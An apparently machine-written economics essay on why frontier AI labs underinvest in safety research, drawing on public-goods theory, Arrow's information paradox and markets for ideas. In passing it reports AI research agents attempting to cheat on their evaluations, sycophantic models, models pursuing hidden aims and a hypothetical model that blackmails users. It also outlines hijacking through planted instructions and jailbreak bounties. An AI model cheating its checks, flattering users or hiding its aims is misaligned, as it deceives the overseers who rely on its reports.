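Olson found that voluntary contributions reach the best level for the group only if members split the cost of each extra unit in proportion to what they gain from it. In the earlier calculation with gradually diminishing returns, the best total for the four labs was $100 million. If each lab paid 25 cents of every dollar, Labs C and D would want to stop at a total of $60 million. If Lab A paid 50 cents, Lab B 20 cents, and Labs C and D 15 cents each, all four would want to spend a total of $100 million.

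### When outside money replaces a lab's own

If the government taxes Lab A $10 million and spends the money on research that Lab A was already funding, Lab A can cut its own research spending by $10 million, which leaves everyone where they started. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that a small redistribution of wealth among contributors doesn't change the total amount of the public good. Larger redistributions can change it because they change who contributes. Andreoni and Kanbur's (2007) *Guest editor's introduction* to a journal issue celebrating the paper lists, among its surprising results, that taxes on contributors can completely displace their voluntary contributions and that making incomes more equal can reduce the supply of the good.

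As the earlier calculation showed, an outside gift can also displace Lab A's $50 million of spending, so only the part of the gift above $50 million adds to the total. A donor can avoid this by choosing projects that no lab would fund. In the fixed-cost example, paying for the $40 million project saves Lab A money but adds no research, while paying for the $300 million project funds research the labs would not have done.

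Complete displacement is less likely if labs have other reasons to pay. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, found that a model in which people care only about the total supply of the good doesn't fit how people give to charity, because the fraction who give in that model shrinks to zero as the economy grows. If Lab A funds research partly to attract researchers, a donor's money is not a full substitute for its own. Barbieri and Malueg found that when contributors have private information, outside money can displace either less or more than an equal amount of private spending. The theory doesn't give a single rate of displacement, so a funder needs evidence about what a particular lab would do.

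### Discovering a method and getting every lab to use it

These calculations add up all the research, whoever does it. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that the supply of a public good can instead depend on the largest contribution ("best-shot") or, as in the weakest-link case described earlier, on the smallest.

Discovering a method is close to the best-shot case. If Lab A's test catches 90% of models with hidden aims and Lab B's catches 60%, every lab will want to use Lab A's test. Lab B's work adds nothing unless its test catches some models that Lab A's misses. Getting every lab to use the test is closer to the weakest-link case.

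Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected people to free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Someone who contributes less to a weakest-link good may lower everyone's benefit, including their own, but someone who contributes nothing to a best-shot good loses nothing if another person contributes enough. This suggests that labs will free-ride more on discovering safety methods than on using them.

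Lab A's large stake is enough to get the method discovered, but a lab that gains little from the method may still refuse to use it. Suppose each lab must spend $18 million on staff and computing power to run Lab A's test. Labs A and B use it, but Labs C and D don't, because they would gain only $15 million each. Lab A could pay each of them slightly more than $3 million to use it. As in the earlier example, $20 million of Lab A's benefit depends on its rivals using the method, so the payments could be worthwhile. Lab A could also release software that makes the test cheaper to run.

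### What the labs have funded

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum. Its AI Safety Fund, set up in October 2023, pays independent researchers from a budget of just over $10 million. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the four founding companies as funders, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

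The fund made its first grants in April 2024. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, names 11 more recipients, who received more than $5 million in total. The fund chose them from over 100 proposals. One recipient, Apollo Research, is working on methods much like the one in the running example, to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims.

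The four companies have pooled very little through this fund for their size. Google and Microsoft each have revenue of well over $100 billion a year, so either could have paid for the whole fund with less than 0.01% of one year's revenue. The fund isn't a measure of the companies' total spending on safety research, because it leaves out their own research teams.

The Forum has not published what each company contributed to the fund, so it is unclear whether the largest ones pay a disproportionate share. Even a full breakdown would be hard to interpret, because the largest member in Olson's theory is the one that gains most from the good, which may not be the company with the most revenue. Google earns much of its revenue from advertising, while Anthropic depends on AI for nearly all of its business, so it could still fit the theory if Anthropic paid more than Google.

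Some labs have also paid for outside research separately. OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for alignment research in December 2023. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the backers of the Alignment Project, a £15 million programme that the UK government launched in July 2025. These contributions fit the prediction that a lab will sometimes pay for research its rivals can use, but they are too small to show whether a lab would pay for a much more expensive project.

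Free tools are another example of one lab paying for something everyone can use. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) released the code for an AI agent that trains models to correct safety failures such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They did the work in an Anthropic programme for outside researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes another study with free code and data. That study cost about $18,000 in AI use and model training, not counting staff. At that price, a large lab could justify paying for a project alone even if it gained very little from it.

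### Sharing data on model copying

In April 2026 the labs were also cooperating to protect their profits. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a more capable one. US officials estimated that unauthorised copying costs American labs billions of dollars in profit each year, according to a person familiar with their findings. If the loss is $2 billion a year, reducing it by 1% would save the labs $20 million a year, about twice the size of the AI Safety Fund.

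Most of this gain goes to the labs themselves, whereas in the running example 90% of the benefit of safety research goes to outsiders. Less copying might even hurt customers, because copied models are often cheaper. The labs argue that the public benefits too, because copied models may lack safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons.

This does not show that labs cooperate only when profits are at stake. Sharing records of suspected copying probably costs much less than funding a research programme. The Forum had also announced an agreement in March 2025, which its members were using by February 2026 to share information about AI threats and vulnerabilities. As Felstead notes, few details of how this works are public, so the two efforts are hard to compare.

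Antitrust law complicates both sharing data on copying and pooling money for research. Hindustan Times reports that uncertainty about what the law allows has limited the data sharing. But the labs have still shared some data, so legal uncertainty alone can't explain why they have pooled so little money.

### When AI systems do the research

If AI systems make safety research much cheaper, a lab may pay alone for projects that once needed an agreement or outside money. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested automated safety research at Anthropic on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. For each problem, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods to correct it, and tried them on a small AI model in runs of about 30 minutes. The agents refined their methods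 for up to 48 hours, guided by scores on several standard tests.

For all ten problems, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had not seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

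An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. The $4 covers only the use of the AI model, not the computing power for training the small models or the work of building the system. Anthropic's April 2026 study, which included training costs, put the figure at $22 an hour.

Suppose an $80 million project consists of $60 million of researchers' time and $20 million of computing power. If an hour of an agent's work at $4 could replace each human hour at $150, the project would cost $21.6 million, and Lab A would pay for it alone, without an agreement. But a $400 million project with $100 million of computing power and $300 million of researchers' time would still cost $108 million, more than the four labs would pay together.

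Costs are likely to fall most for problems with good tests. An agent can try hundreds of ways to make a model less sycophantic because it can measure the results. Detecting hidden aims is harder, since researchers must first find a reliable way to tell whether a model has them. Anthropic suggested that evaluation, rather than coming up with ideas, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research. Rival labs can also share good tests, so each may free-ride on the others' work to develop them.

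Success on small models also doesn't guarantee success on the models that labs sell. When Anthropic applied the best method from its April study to Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement. In August, it reported more encouraging results. Agents using Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the released model closed 72%. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training. It also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work, so labs still have to pay for checking.

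Cheaper research doesn't necessarily reduce the shortfall in spending. Under the earlier formula, if research becomes ten times cheaper, each dollar buys ten times as much research, but the benefit of spending one more dollar is unchanged. Lab A still spends $50 million, and the social benchmark is still $1,000 million. Society gains about $2,300 million from the extra research that the same $50 million now buys. Raising spending to the benchmark would add another $2,046 million, the same amount as before costs fell.

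## Why safety know-how is hard to sell

If a lab could charge its rivals for a safety method, it would recover some of the value it gives away by publishing. In the running example, if Lab A could charge the other three labs the full value of the method for detecting hidden aims, it would gain $100 million instead of $50 million, and it would take on research it now turns down. But labs seem to sell alignment methods to each other rarely, if ever. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives the classic explanation of why such sales are difficult.

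### Arrow's information paradox

Information costs little to copy. A lab that buys a training method can pass it on to others and keep using it, so the first sale can end the seller's monopoly. Gans and Stern (2008) add in *Is there a market for ideas?* that if the first buyer can become a competing seller, the price should fall to zero. Every buyer would then rather wait for someone else to buy first.

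Buyers don't know what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, but by then they already have it and need not pay. Arrow called this a "fundamental paradox". Sellers could avoid the problem if the law gave them complete control over how others use their information, because they could show it to everyone and charge for its use. When sellers lack that control, a buyer may offer what similar information has been worth on average, which is too much for a weak finding and too little for a strong one.

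Arrow expected the problem to be worst for basic research, because its value to later research is largely guesswork and buyers are likely to underestimate it. Much alignment research fits this description. A new way of reading a model's internal state could be very valuable in five years but do nothing for a product today.

### An attempted sale between two labs

Suppose Lab A tells Lab D that its method finds 90% of models with hidden aims, and Lab D asks how it knows. Lab A then has to describe its test models, which it trained to pursue hidden aims. The description reveals something about how Lab A trains its models and which failures worry it most. It may also reveal the main idea behind the method, for example that a particular signal inside a model changes when the model is concealing something. Competent researchers may not need much more than that to build their own version.

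Lab D also wants to know whether the method works on its own models, which differ from Lab A's in design and training. Either Lab A must hand over the code so that Lab D can run the test, or Lab D must let a competitor run it and examine the inside of its model.

If the method finds a hidden aim, Lab D can investigate and confirm it, but Lab A also learns about a serious flaw in a competitor's model. If the method finds nothing, Lab D can't tell whether its model is sound or the method has failed. Lab D could test the method by planting a hidden aim in a copy of its model, but this takes time and computing power, and a method that finds a planted aim may still miss one that arose by accident.

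These doubts can prevent a sale that would benefit both labs. In this illustration, a working method is worth $15 million to Lab D but costs $6 million to run, so Lab D would pay up to $9 million if it were certain the method worked. Before seeing the method, Lab D thinks it has a 40% chance of working on its models, so it offers at most $3.6 million. The sale would cost Lab A $10 million by revealing training details but gain it $5 million by lowering the risk of an accident at Lab D. Lab A therefore asks for at least $5 million, and the sale fails.

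Lab D's offer would be low even without this uncertainty. If checks at each of the three rivals do outsiders the same amount of good, Lab D's use of the method is worth $180 million to people outside the industry. Lab D would pay at most $9 million, because it bears so little of the harm the method prevents.

### Patents and trade secrets

With a patent, Lab A could describe its method openly and still charge for it. Gans and Stern argue that property rights let a seller show an idea to several buyers at once and use licence terms to stop them from reselling it. But the owner has to be able to tell when someone is using the method. Rivals train their models in private, and a finished model may show no trace of it. Many alignment methods might also not qualify for a patent. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable.

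Arrow doubted that patents could cover all the uses of a discovery. Suppose an inventor finds that a metal resists heat. Manufacturers who use the metal for that reason should pay the inventor. So should anyone who tests similar metals because of the discovery, and anyone who benefits from those tests. No workable patent system could collect all these payments. Similarly, a lab that reads about a way to detect hidden aims might develop a different one it wouldn't otherwise have thought of, without owing anything for the idea.

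Arrow also calculated what an inventor could earn from a process that lowers an industry's costs, assuming no problems with enforcement. If the saving is moderate, the inventor can collect the whole benefit in royalties, but if it is large, prices fall and customers get part of the benefit for free. For safety research, the part the inventor can't collect can be much larger, because people outside the industry don't need a licence to benefit from a safer model. Even a perfect patent would bring Lab A none of the $900 million that the method is worth to those people.

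Trade secret law lets a company sue someone who steals confidential information or breaks a promise to protect it, but not a rival who makes the same discovery independently. The law helps a lab keep a method secret, but the lab still has to reveal something about the method to sell it. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) presents a model in which inventors with weak property rights protect large inventions mainly through secrecy. If labs do the same, their most valuable methods may be the hardest for rivals to buy.

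### Confidentiality agreements

Lab D could promise in a contract not to use or share what it sees unless it buys the method. *Attracting Skeptical Buyers* (Anton and Yao, 2008) explains why such promises are hard to enforce. A court has to establish what each side knew, when it knew it, and whether the buyer used what the seller disclosed. This is especially difficult if the buyer was already working on the same problem, as frontier labs often are.

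The agreement can also deter an honest buyer. If Lab D looks at the method, declines to buy it and publishes something similar a year later, it may face a lawsuit even if it developed its version independently, so refusing to look is safer. Anton and Yao cite a survey in which nearly half of 243 corporations would examine an unsolicited idea only if the inventor first waived confidentiality.

In their model, sellers with strong ideas may sign such a waiver to attract more buyers. Sellers with weak ideas sign it too, so those with strong ideas have to disclose more to distinguish themselves. Stronger legal protection for disclosed ideas therefore does not always give inventors more reason to invent.

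### Revealing part of the method

A seller can give away part of an idea to show that the rest is worth buying. In *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002), two competing buyers see the free part and then bid for the rest. The seller also puts up a bond, money that it loses if the winning buyer earns nothing from the idea. A seller with a weak idea is more likely to lose the bond, so accepting that risk makes a seller more believable.

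The table applies the paper's formulas to an invented case. Each buyer has a 20% chance of developing a successful product alone, and the seller's full knowledge would raise this to 60%. A buyer earns $100 million if it succeeds and its competitor fails, and nothing otherwise.

| Seller's bond ($ million) | Each buyer's chance of success after the free disclosure | Seller's expected earnings ($ million) |
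|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 10 |
| 10 | 40% | 20 |
| 15 | 30% | 30 |

A seller with no bond has to give everything away and earns nothing. If the buyers knew the idea's value from the start, the seller would earn $40 million without giving anything away.

Frontier labs could easily afford bonds of this size, but the contract must depend on a result that a court can observe, such as profit from a successful product. A method for detecting hidden aims succeeds if it helps prevent a disaster, but years may pass without one even if the method is useless. A bond would work better for a method that reduces refusals of harmless requests, because both labs could measure the change within days.

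### Getting paid because a rival might find out

*Expropriation and Inventions* (Anton and Yao, 1994) found that an inventor with little money and no legal protection can reveal an entire invention and still expect a sizable share of its value. The buyer already has the invention but pays the inventor not to tell a competitor. *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (Anton and Yao, 2005) calls this the "blackmail" model.

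Suppose a startup shows a new method to Lab C. If only Lab C has the method, it earns an extra $30 million. If Lab B also gets it, each lab earns an extra $10 million. If Lab C refuses to pay, the startup can sell the method to Lab B for up to $10 million. This threat is credible because the startup would profit from the sale, so Lab C has to offer the startup about $10 million. Lab C then keeps $20 million, more than the $10 million it would earn if Lab B also had the method.

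The threat can fail for safety methods because a lab may want its rivals to have them. Suppose the startup shows Lab A the method for detecting hidden aims. Using the earlier figures, exclusivity is worth $5 million to Lab A and its rivals' use of the method is worth $20 million. Lab A would be $15 million better off if the startup told Lab A's rivals, so it has no reason to pay the startup not to tell them.

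The threat works again if the exclusivity profit is $30 million, because Lab A would then lose $10 million if its rivals learned the method. The startup could get up to $10 million for keeping quiet, but its secrecy would cost society $610 million on the earlier figures.

A lab that sells its own method has less power than a startup to pressure a buyer by threatening to share the method with the buyer's competitors. If Lab A sells to Lab D but keeps using the method, Lab D already has one competitor with the method and loses less if Lab B gets it too.

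The 2005 paper also considers a seller who can protect only part of an idea. In its model, the seller earns more by selling the protected part first than by selling both parts together, because the money from the first sale can serve as a bond for the second. A safety startup could license its auditing software first and then sell its knowledge of how to adapt the software to a new AI model. This would help a small company more than a frontier lab, which already has plenty of money for a bond.

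### When buyers cannot tell good methods from bad

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how low-quality goods can drive out high-quality ones. Owners of used cars know more about the cars' condition than buyers do. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, all the cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they don't sell, and the average quality of the cars on offer falls. Buyers then offer even less, and trade may eventually stop.

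Suppose safety methods are worth anywhere from nothing to $20 million to a buyer, with all values equally likely, and each seller would accept two-thirds of its method's value. At a price of $10 million, sellers offer methods worth up to $15 million, with an average of $7.5 million, so buyers who can't tell the methods apart refuse. The same happens at $6 million, where the methods on offer are worth an average of $4.5 million. No sale happens at any price, even though every method is worth more to a buyer than its seller would accept.

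In Akerlof's model, trade is possible if both sides are equally uncertain. This is a reason to commission research instead of buying a finished result, because before a project starts, the researchers may know little more than their customer about whether it will succeed. The customer pays for the work and owns whatever it produces. But Arrow pointed out that researchers who get paid whatever happens have less reason to succeed. The hope of winning the next contract reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

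A trusted middleman could also help. Akerlof noted that merchants who can identify quality can profit from doing so. Anton and Yao suggest that intermediaries such as venture capitalists can value an idea and are less tempted to take it than a direct buyer. In the sale between Labs A and D, an independent evaluator could plant hidden aims in a copy of Lab D's model, run Lab A's method on it, and report only how many the method found. Lab D would learn whether the method was worth buying but not how it worked. But both labs would have to trust the evaluator with some of their most valuable secrets.

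### Knowledge that moves with people

Some of what a lab knows never appears in its papers or code. A researcher who has audited dozens of models learns which odd results deserve attention and which approaches have already failed. Economists call skill that is hard to write down tacit knowledge. Gans and Stern treat tacit know-how about production processes as an example of knowledge that users can't easily reproduce for others. Such knowledge is easier to sell because a buyer can watch an expert at work without acquiring the expert's skill.

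Labs usually buy tacit knowledge by hiring people who have it. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for aligning highly capable AI, moved to Anthropic to do similar work. California courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so frontier labs based there can't easily prevent such moves. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to manage severe risks from its models, at $555,000 a year plus shares.

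A lab can gain a rival's experience by hiring the rival's researchers, but the payment goes to the researchers, not to the lab that funded their work. If Lab A spends $20 million on a project and Lab D then hires two of its researchers, Lab A gets none of its money back and may have to raise salaries to keep the rest of the team. Labs can therefore pay safety researchers well and still spend too little on safety research.

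### Markets that already exist

Companies can buy know-how along with the business that developed it. In September 2025 F5, which sells network security products, agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, whose software tests and filters AI systems for businesses. An acquisition includes the staff, code and customers, so the buyer doesn't have to value each idea separately. *Verifying High Quality* (Norbäck, Persson and Svensson, 2017) models why an inventor might build a business around an invention before selling it. In the model, success in the market proves that the invention is good, and established companies will then pay a high price to keep it from their rivals.

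Labs also pay people to attack their models and report what goes wrong, which is known as red-teaming. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that consistently gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic can test a reported jailbreak in minutes. The finder has to reveal it before getting paid, but Anthropic has good reason to pay if it wants more reports. Other red-teamers charge for their time. Arrow compared research contracts to professional services, in which the client pays for an expert's best judgment rather than a particular result.

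Sellers of safeguard software can let customers try a product without revealing how it works. A customer can send a filter 1,000 known attacks and count how many it blocks while the code stays on the seller's servers. But free alternatives limit what sellers can charge. Meta, for example, gives away Llama Guard, a model that detects harmful requests and answers.

Some insurers sell cover for failures of AI products. Trout's examples include the startup Armilla AI, the established companies Chubb and Munich Re, and his own employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. An insurer that has to pay for a product's failures has reason to check it, so customers can treat an offer of cover as some evidence of quality. Trout notes that these policies cover only small and medium-sized product accidents, so they create little demand for methods aimed at catastrophes.

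All these buyers can judge what they are getting without receiving the know-how behind it. Some of that know-how is of little use to anyone else, since a list of one model's weaknesses may not apply to a competitor's. A general alignment method is different because every lab could use it, and a buyer may learn it just from hearing it explained. Lab A could avoid this by selling audits instead of the method, but its rivals would then have to let it inspect their models. An independent company could sell the same service more easily.

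### Is the real problem a lack of demand?

Labs may buy few safety methods because they don't want them enough to pay. They can also read about many of these methods for free. Gans and Stern observe that ideas are free in the most active exchanges, including academic science, and that some of the strongest objections to charging come from the people who produce the ideas. The lack of sales could therefore reflect a custom of free exchange rather than a failed market.

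Low demand would also explain much more of the shortfall in the running example. Even a perfect market, in which Lab A could charge each rival the full value of its research, would end only the free-riding among labs, which accounts for $50 million of the $950 million shortfall. The other $900 million would remain, because buying research gives labs no more reason to pay for benefits to outsiders than doing the research themselves.

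Labs clearly have some demand for safety know-how, since they compete for safety researchers and pay for red-teaming. How they treat free methods would give a better idea of how large that demand is. If they quickly put staff and computing power into using published safety research, they value it, and the difficulty of selling such know-how becomes a more plausible reason for the lack of sales. If they ignore free methods, a better market would not help much. Duplicated work would also be evidence of demand. If three labs each spent $10 million to rediscover something a fourth already knew, they would probably have paid the fourth for it if they could have checked it first.

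Arrow's paradox also applies to sales of capability know-how. In 2024, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license technology from Character.AI, a chatbot startup, and hired its founders as part of the deal. This suggests that buyers can get around the paradox when they want something badly enough. But it was a single deal, and Google got the people as well as the technology. The evidence that demand for safety is low would be stronger if companies regularly sold capability methods without staff but never sold safety methods.

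A funder could test the two explanations by paying an independent evaluator to try several unpublished safety methods on labs' own models and report only the results. If labs then bought the methods that worked, uncertainty about quality had probably held back sales. If they still refused at prices the sellers would accept, low demand would be the better explanation.

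## Which safety work customers pay for

If customers prefer a safer model, a lab can recover the cost of safety work by charging more or winning business from competitors. Economists call this product differentiation, which means making a product different from its rivals in a way that some buyers will pay for.

Safety sets a product apart only if buyers value safety and can observe it. Suppose chatbot errors cost an insurance company $200,000 a year, and Lab A correctly claims that its model would halve the loss. The company would pay up to $100,000 a year extra for the model if it could confirm the claim. If it thinks the claim has only a 30% chance of being true, it would pay at most $30,000 extra.

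Suppose Lab A has found a way to reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. A company with $100 million to lose would value this at only $10,000, even if it were sure the method worked. It would also be just as protected if other customers paid and it didn't, so customers have the same reason to free-ride as labs do.

### What buyers value and what they can check

The table applies both tests to five kinds of safety work. Hijacking means hiding instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent acts against its user. Loss of control means AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them.

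| Safety work | Do business buyers value it? | Can they check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Making answers more reliable | Yes, because errors cost them money | Yes, by trying the model on their own work |
| Protecting customers' data | Yes, because leaks bring fines and lawsuits | Partly, through contracts and outside audits |
| Resisting hijacking | Yes, if agents can reach their files or accounts | Partly, by attacking a test system |
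| Refusing to help make weapons | Little, because most victims would be strangers | Partly, but few have the expertise |
| Preventing loss of control | Somewhat, but most of the harm would fall on others | No, because a model may behave well only in tests |

Some customers want less safety. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The customer wants the image and the harm falls on someone else, so a lab that blocks such requests may lose a sale.

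### How human feedback became a selling point

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known piece of alignment research to become a commercial advantage. People compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip.

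In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small version of its language model GPT-3 trained with the method to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Training the full-size GPT-3 this way took less than 2% of the computing power that its original training had needed. OpenAI used the same approach in ChatGPT later that year, and its main rivals trained their chatbots in similar ways.

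Customers could immediately see that the new models followed instructions better. ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from human feedback. Critics argue that the method mainly sped up the race by making chatbots profitable. Its defenders reply that labs would have found another way to make their models useful, and that human feedback also trained models to refuse harmful requests.

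Customers may notice a model's faults and still want to keep it. Training a model to please people can make it flatter them, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too sycophantic. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, many users complained that they missed its warmth, and the company brought it back for paying customers.

### The dispute over safetywashing

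When safety work also improves the product, a lab can present gains in capability as gains in safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, with the models' general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. On many of the benchmarks, safety scores closely tracked capability. A lab might therefore improve its scores on these benchmarks by building a more capable model, without doing any safety research.

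If a safety score rises with capability, labs will probably improve it without a funder's money, so that money will do more good elsewhere. Users still benefit from the improvement. A hospital, for example, is better off with a model that makes fewer false claims, even if the change came from a bigger training run.

The correlation doesn't prove that capability caused the better safety scores, because labs with more money may spend more on both capability and safety. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, as the paper acknowledges. A test that gave random scores would be uncorrelated with capability but would not measure safety.

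### Tsoy's model of a lab and its business clients

Frontier labs often sell to companies that build the labs' models into their own products. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) asks how much such a lab and its clients would spend on safety. Tsoy's example is competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies, not the lab (the "provider"), suffer the reputational damage.

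The model has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. It bargains with each client over the fee for using its AI model.
3. Each client decides how much extra safety training to do for its own product.
4. The clients decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Safety training reduces the cost of accidents, with diminishing returns. A client's cost per item, before the provider's fee, is

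c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b measures the accident costs that training can reduce. The client's own safety training is k and the provider's is n. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's training carries over to the client's work, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents.

A travel agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from other agencies. Because part of its gain comes at their expense, clients in this model always aim for more safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. Whether they also aim for more than is best for the industry and its customers together depends on how strongly they compete.

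The table applies Tsoy's formulas to an invented case in which four clients each do some of their own training. Doubling total effective training halves the avoidable cost of accidents.

| Similarity of clients' products (0 = unrelated, 1 = identical) | Safety compared with the best level for industry profit | Safety compared with the best level for industry and customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% higher | 14% lower |
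| 0.5 | 41% higher | 6% lower |
| 0.8 | 73% higher | 5% higher |

The lab may do too little safety training because it has to pay for the training before it bargains over fees. Suppose training that costs the lab $3 million would save each of the four agencies $1 million. The $4 million total saving would justify the training. But if the lab has half the bargaining power, it can raise its fees by only $2 million altogether, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be better off paying the lab more, but they negotiate separately after the lab has decided.

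The agencies' chatbots may be just as safe despite this shortfall. As long as clients do some training themselves, they do more when the provider does less, and the final level of safety stays the same. The shortfall then only wastes money, because four agencies pay for work that the lab could have done once. The provider determines the final level of safety only if it does so much training that clients do none. That level may be higher than the one that maximizes industry profit, because lower costs are worth more to competing clients than to the industry as a whole.

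Tsoy argues that adding more providers would lower their fees without changing how much safety training they do. But this depends on clients finding it hard to switch. If switching were free, providers would compete until they earned nothing from their clients and left the market. Switching between real labs seems fairly easy. 52% of businesses that use OpenAI or Anthropic use both, according to the corporate card and payment software company Ramp (2026).

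The model covers frequent, low-impact errors, which more training data predictably reduces, and it explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The benchmarks in the table also leave out harm to anyone outside the market. The provider spends money on collecting data for existing training methods, not on discovering new ones. Tsoy's finding that clients overinvest therefore applies to the top rows of the earlier table of safety work, but not to research on preventing loss of control.

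### When one lab's accident damages trust in all of them

After a scandal over a rare failure such as blackmail, other labs can't easily prove that their models are safer. To be 95% confident that a model blackmails fewer than one user in ten million, a tester would need about 30 million conversations that resemble real use, without a single case of blackmail.

Suppose Lab D causes an accident that costs the four labs in the running example $100 million in profit. If customers lose trust in all of them equally, the labs share the loss in proportion to their size. Lab A loses $50 million, Lab B $20 million, and Labs C and D $15 million each. Lab D would therefore spend at most $15 million to prevent the accident, even if it were otherwise certain to happen. Lab A would gain up to $50 million by helping Lab D prevent it.

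Now suppose customers can tell that only Lab D has the problem, and they move business worth $60 million in profit to its rivals. Lab D would spend up to $60 million to prevent the accident, but its rivals would have no commercial reason to help. Making accidents easier to trace therefore gives each lab more reason to be careful and less reason to share its safety methods.

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is a rough test of how business customers react to such incidents. If they punish the lab responsible, OpenAI should have lost customers afterwards. If they lose trust in every lab, fewer businesses should have paid for AI at all. Ramp tracks the share of its US business customers that pay each AI company. The June figures in the table come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, and the later ones from *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and its sequels, *Part 2* and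 *Part 3*.

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% |
| September | 40.6% | 43.8% |

OpenAI's share rose every month. The share of businesses paying for any AI also kept rising, by 0.40 percentage points in August and 0.62 in September. Neither prediction came true, at least on this measure.

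The test could easily miss a smaller effect. A business that moved half its work from OpenAI to Anthropic would still count as a customer of both. In September, OpenAI also released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which may have attracted customers who would otherwise have stayed away. Anthropic's models had broken into other companies too, so a worried customer could not avoid the problem by switching to Anthropic. The breach also harmed Hugging Face rather than OpenAI's business customers.

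### What business buyers say they want

Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) surveyed 3,003 US managers in July about how their companies choose AI platforms. At companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78% of managers called accurate, high-quality answers very important, 75% said the same of security, privacy and data handling, 73% of legal and compliance requirements, and 52% of total cost. Among large companies that had changed their AI setup in the past year, 48% gave security, privacy or data governance as a major reason, and 49% cited better quality.

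These answers suggest that buyers care about the kinds of safety that protect their own business. None of the criteria that Morning Consult reports figures for is about losing control of AI. Even for data protection, managers may be less willing to pay than their answers imply.

In an older survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, quoted by Willison (2024), 46% of organisations cited security and safety as a reason for switching models, more than cited price or performance. But that answer covered both protecting a company's secrets and making a model behave well, so a company that switched to keep its files private would count the same as one worried about dangerous AI.

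A lab known for safety doesn't necessarily win buyers' general trust. In *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Advantage*, another Morning Consult analysis, Pink found that business buyers were unusually likely to associate Anthropic with audit readiness. But they were slightly less likely than expected to associate it with "trustworthy AI" in general, and also less likely to associate it with measurable results, which may matter more when they decide what to buy.

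### Does Anthropic's growth show that safety sells?

Anthropic presents itself as a safety-focused lab, so its commercial success might suggest that customers pay for safety. VentureBeat makes this case, arguing that businesses choose its Claude models because they are more predictable, not because they are smarter. It cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models in 2025 and OpenAI 27%.

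Anthropic leads among Ramp's customers, but they are not typical of all companies, and other surveys don't show such a lead. The investment firm a16z surveyed technology chiefs at large companies and put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%, according to The Decoder. In Morning Consult's survey, 20% of the largest companies had approved or were using Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT Enterprise and 73% for Microsoft Copilot.

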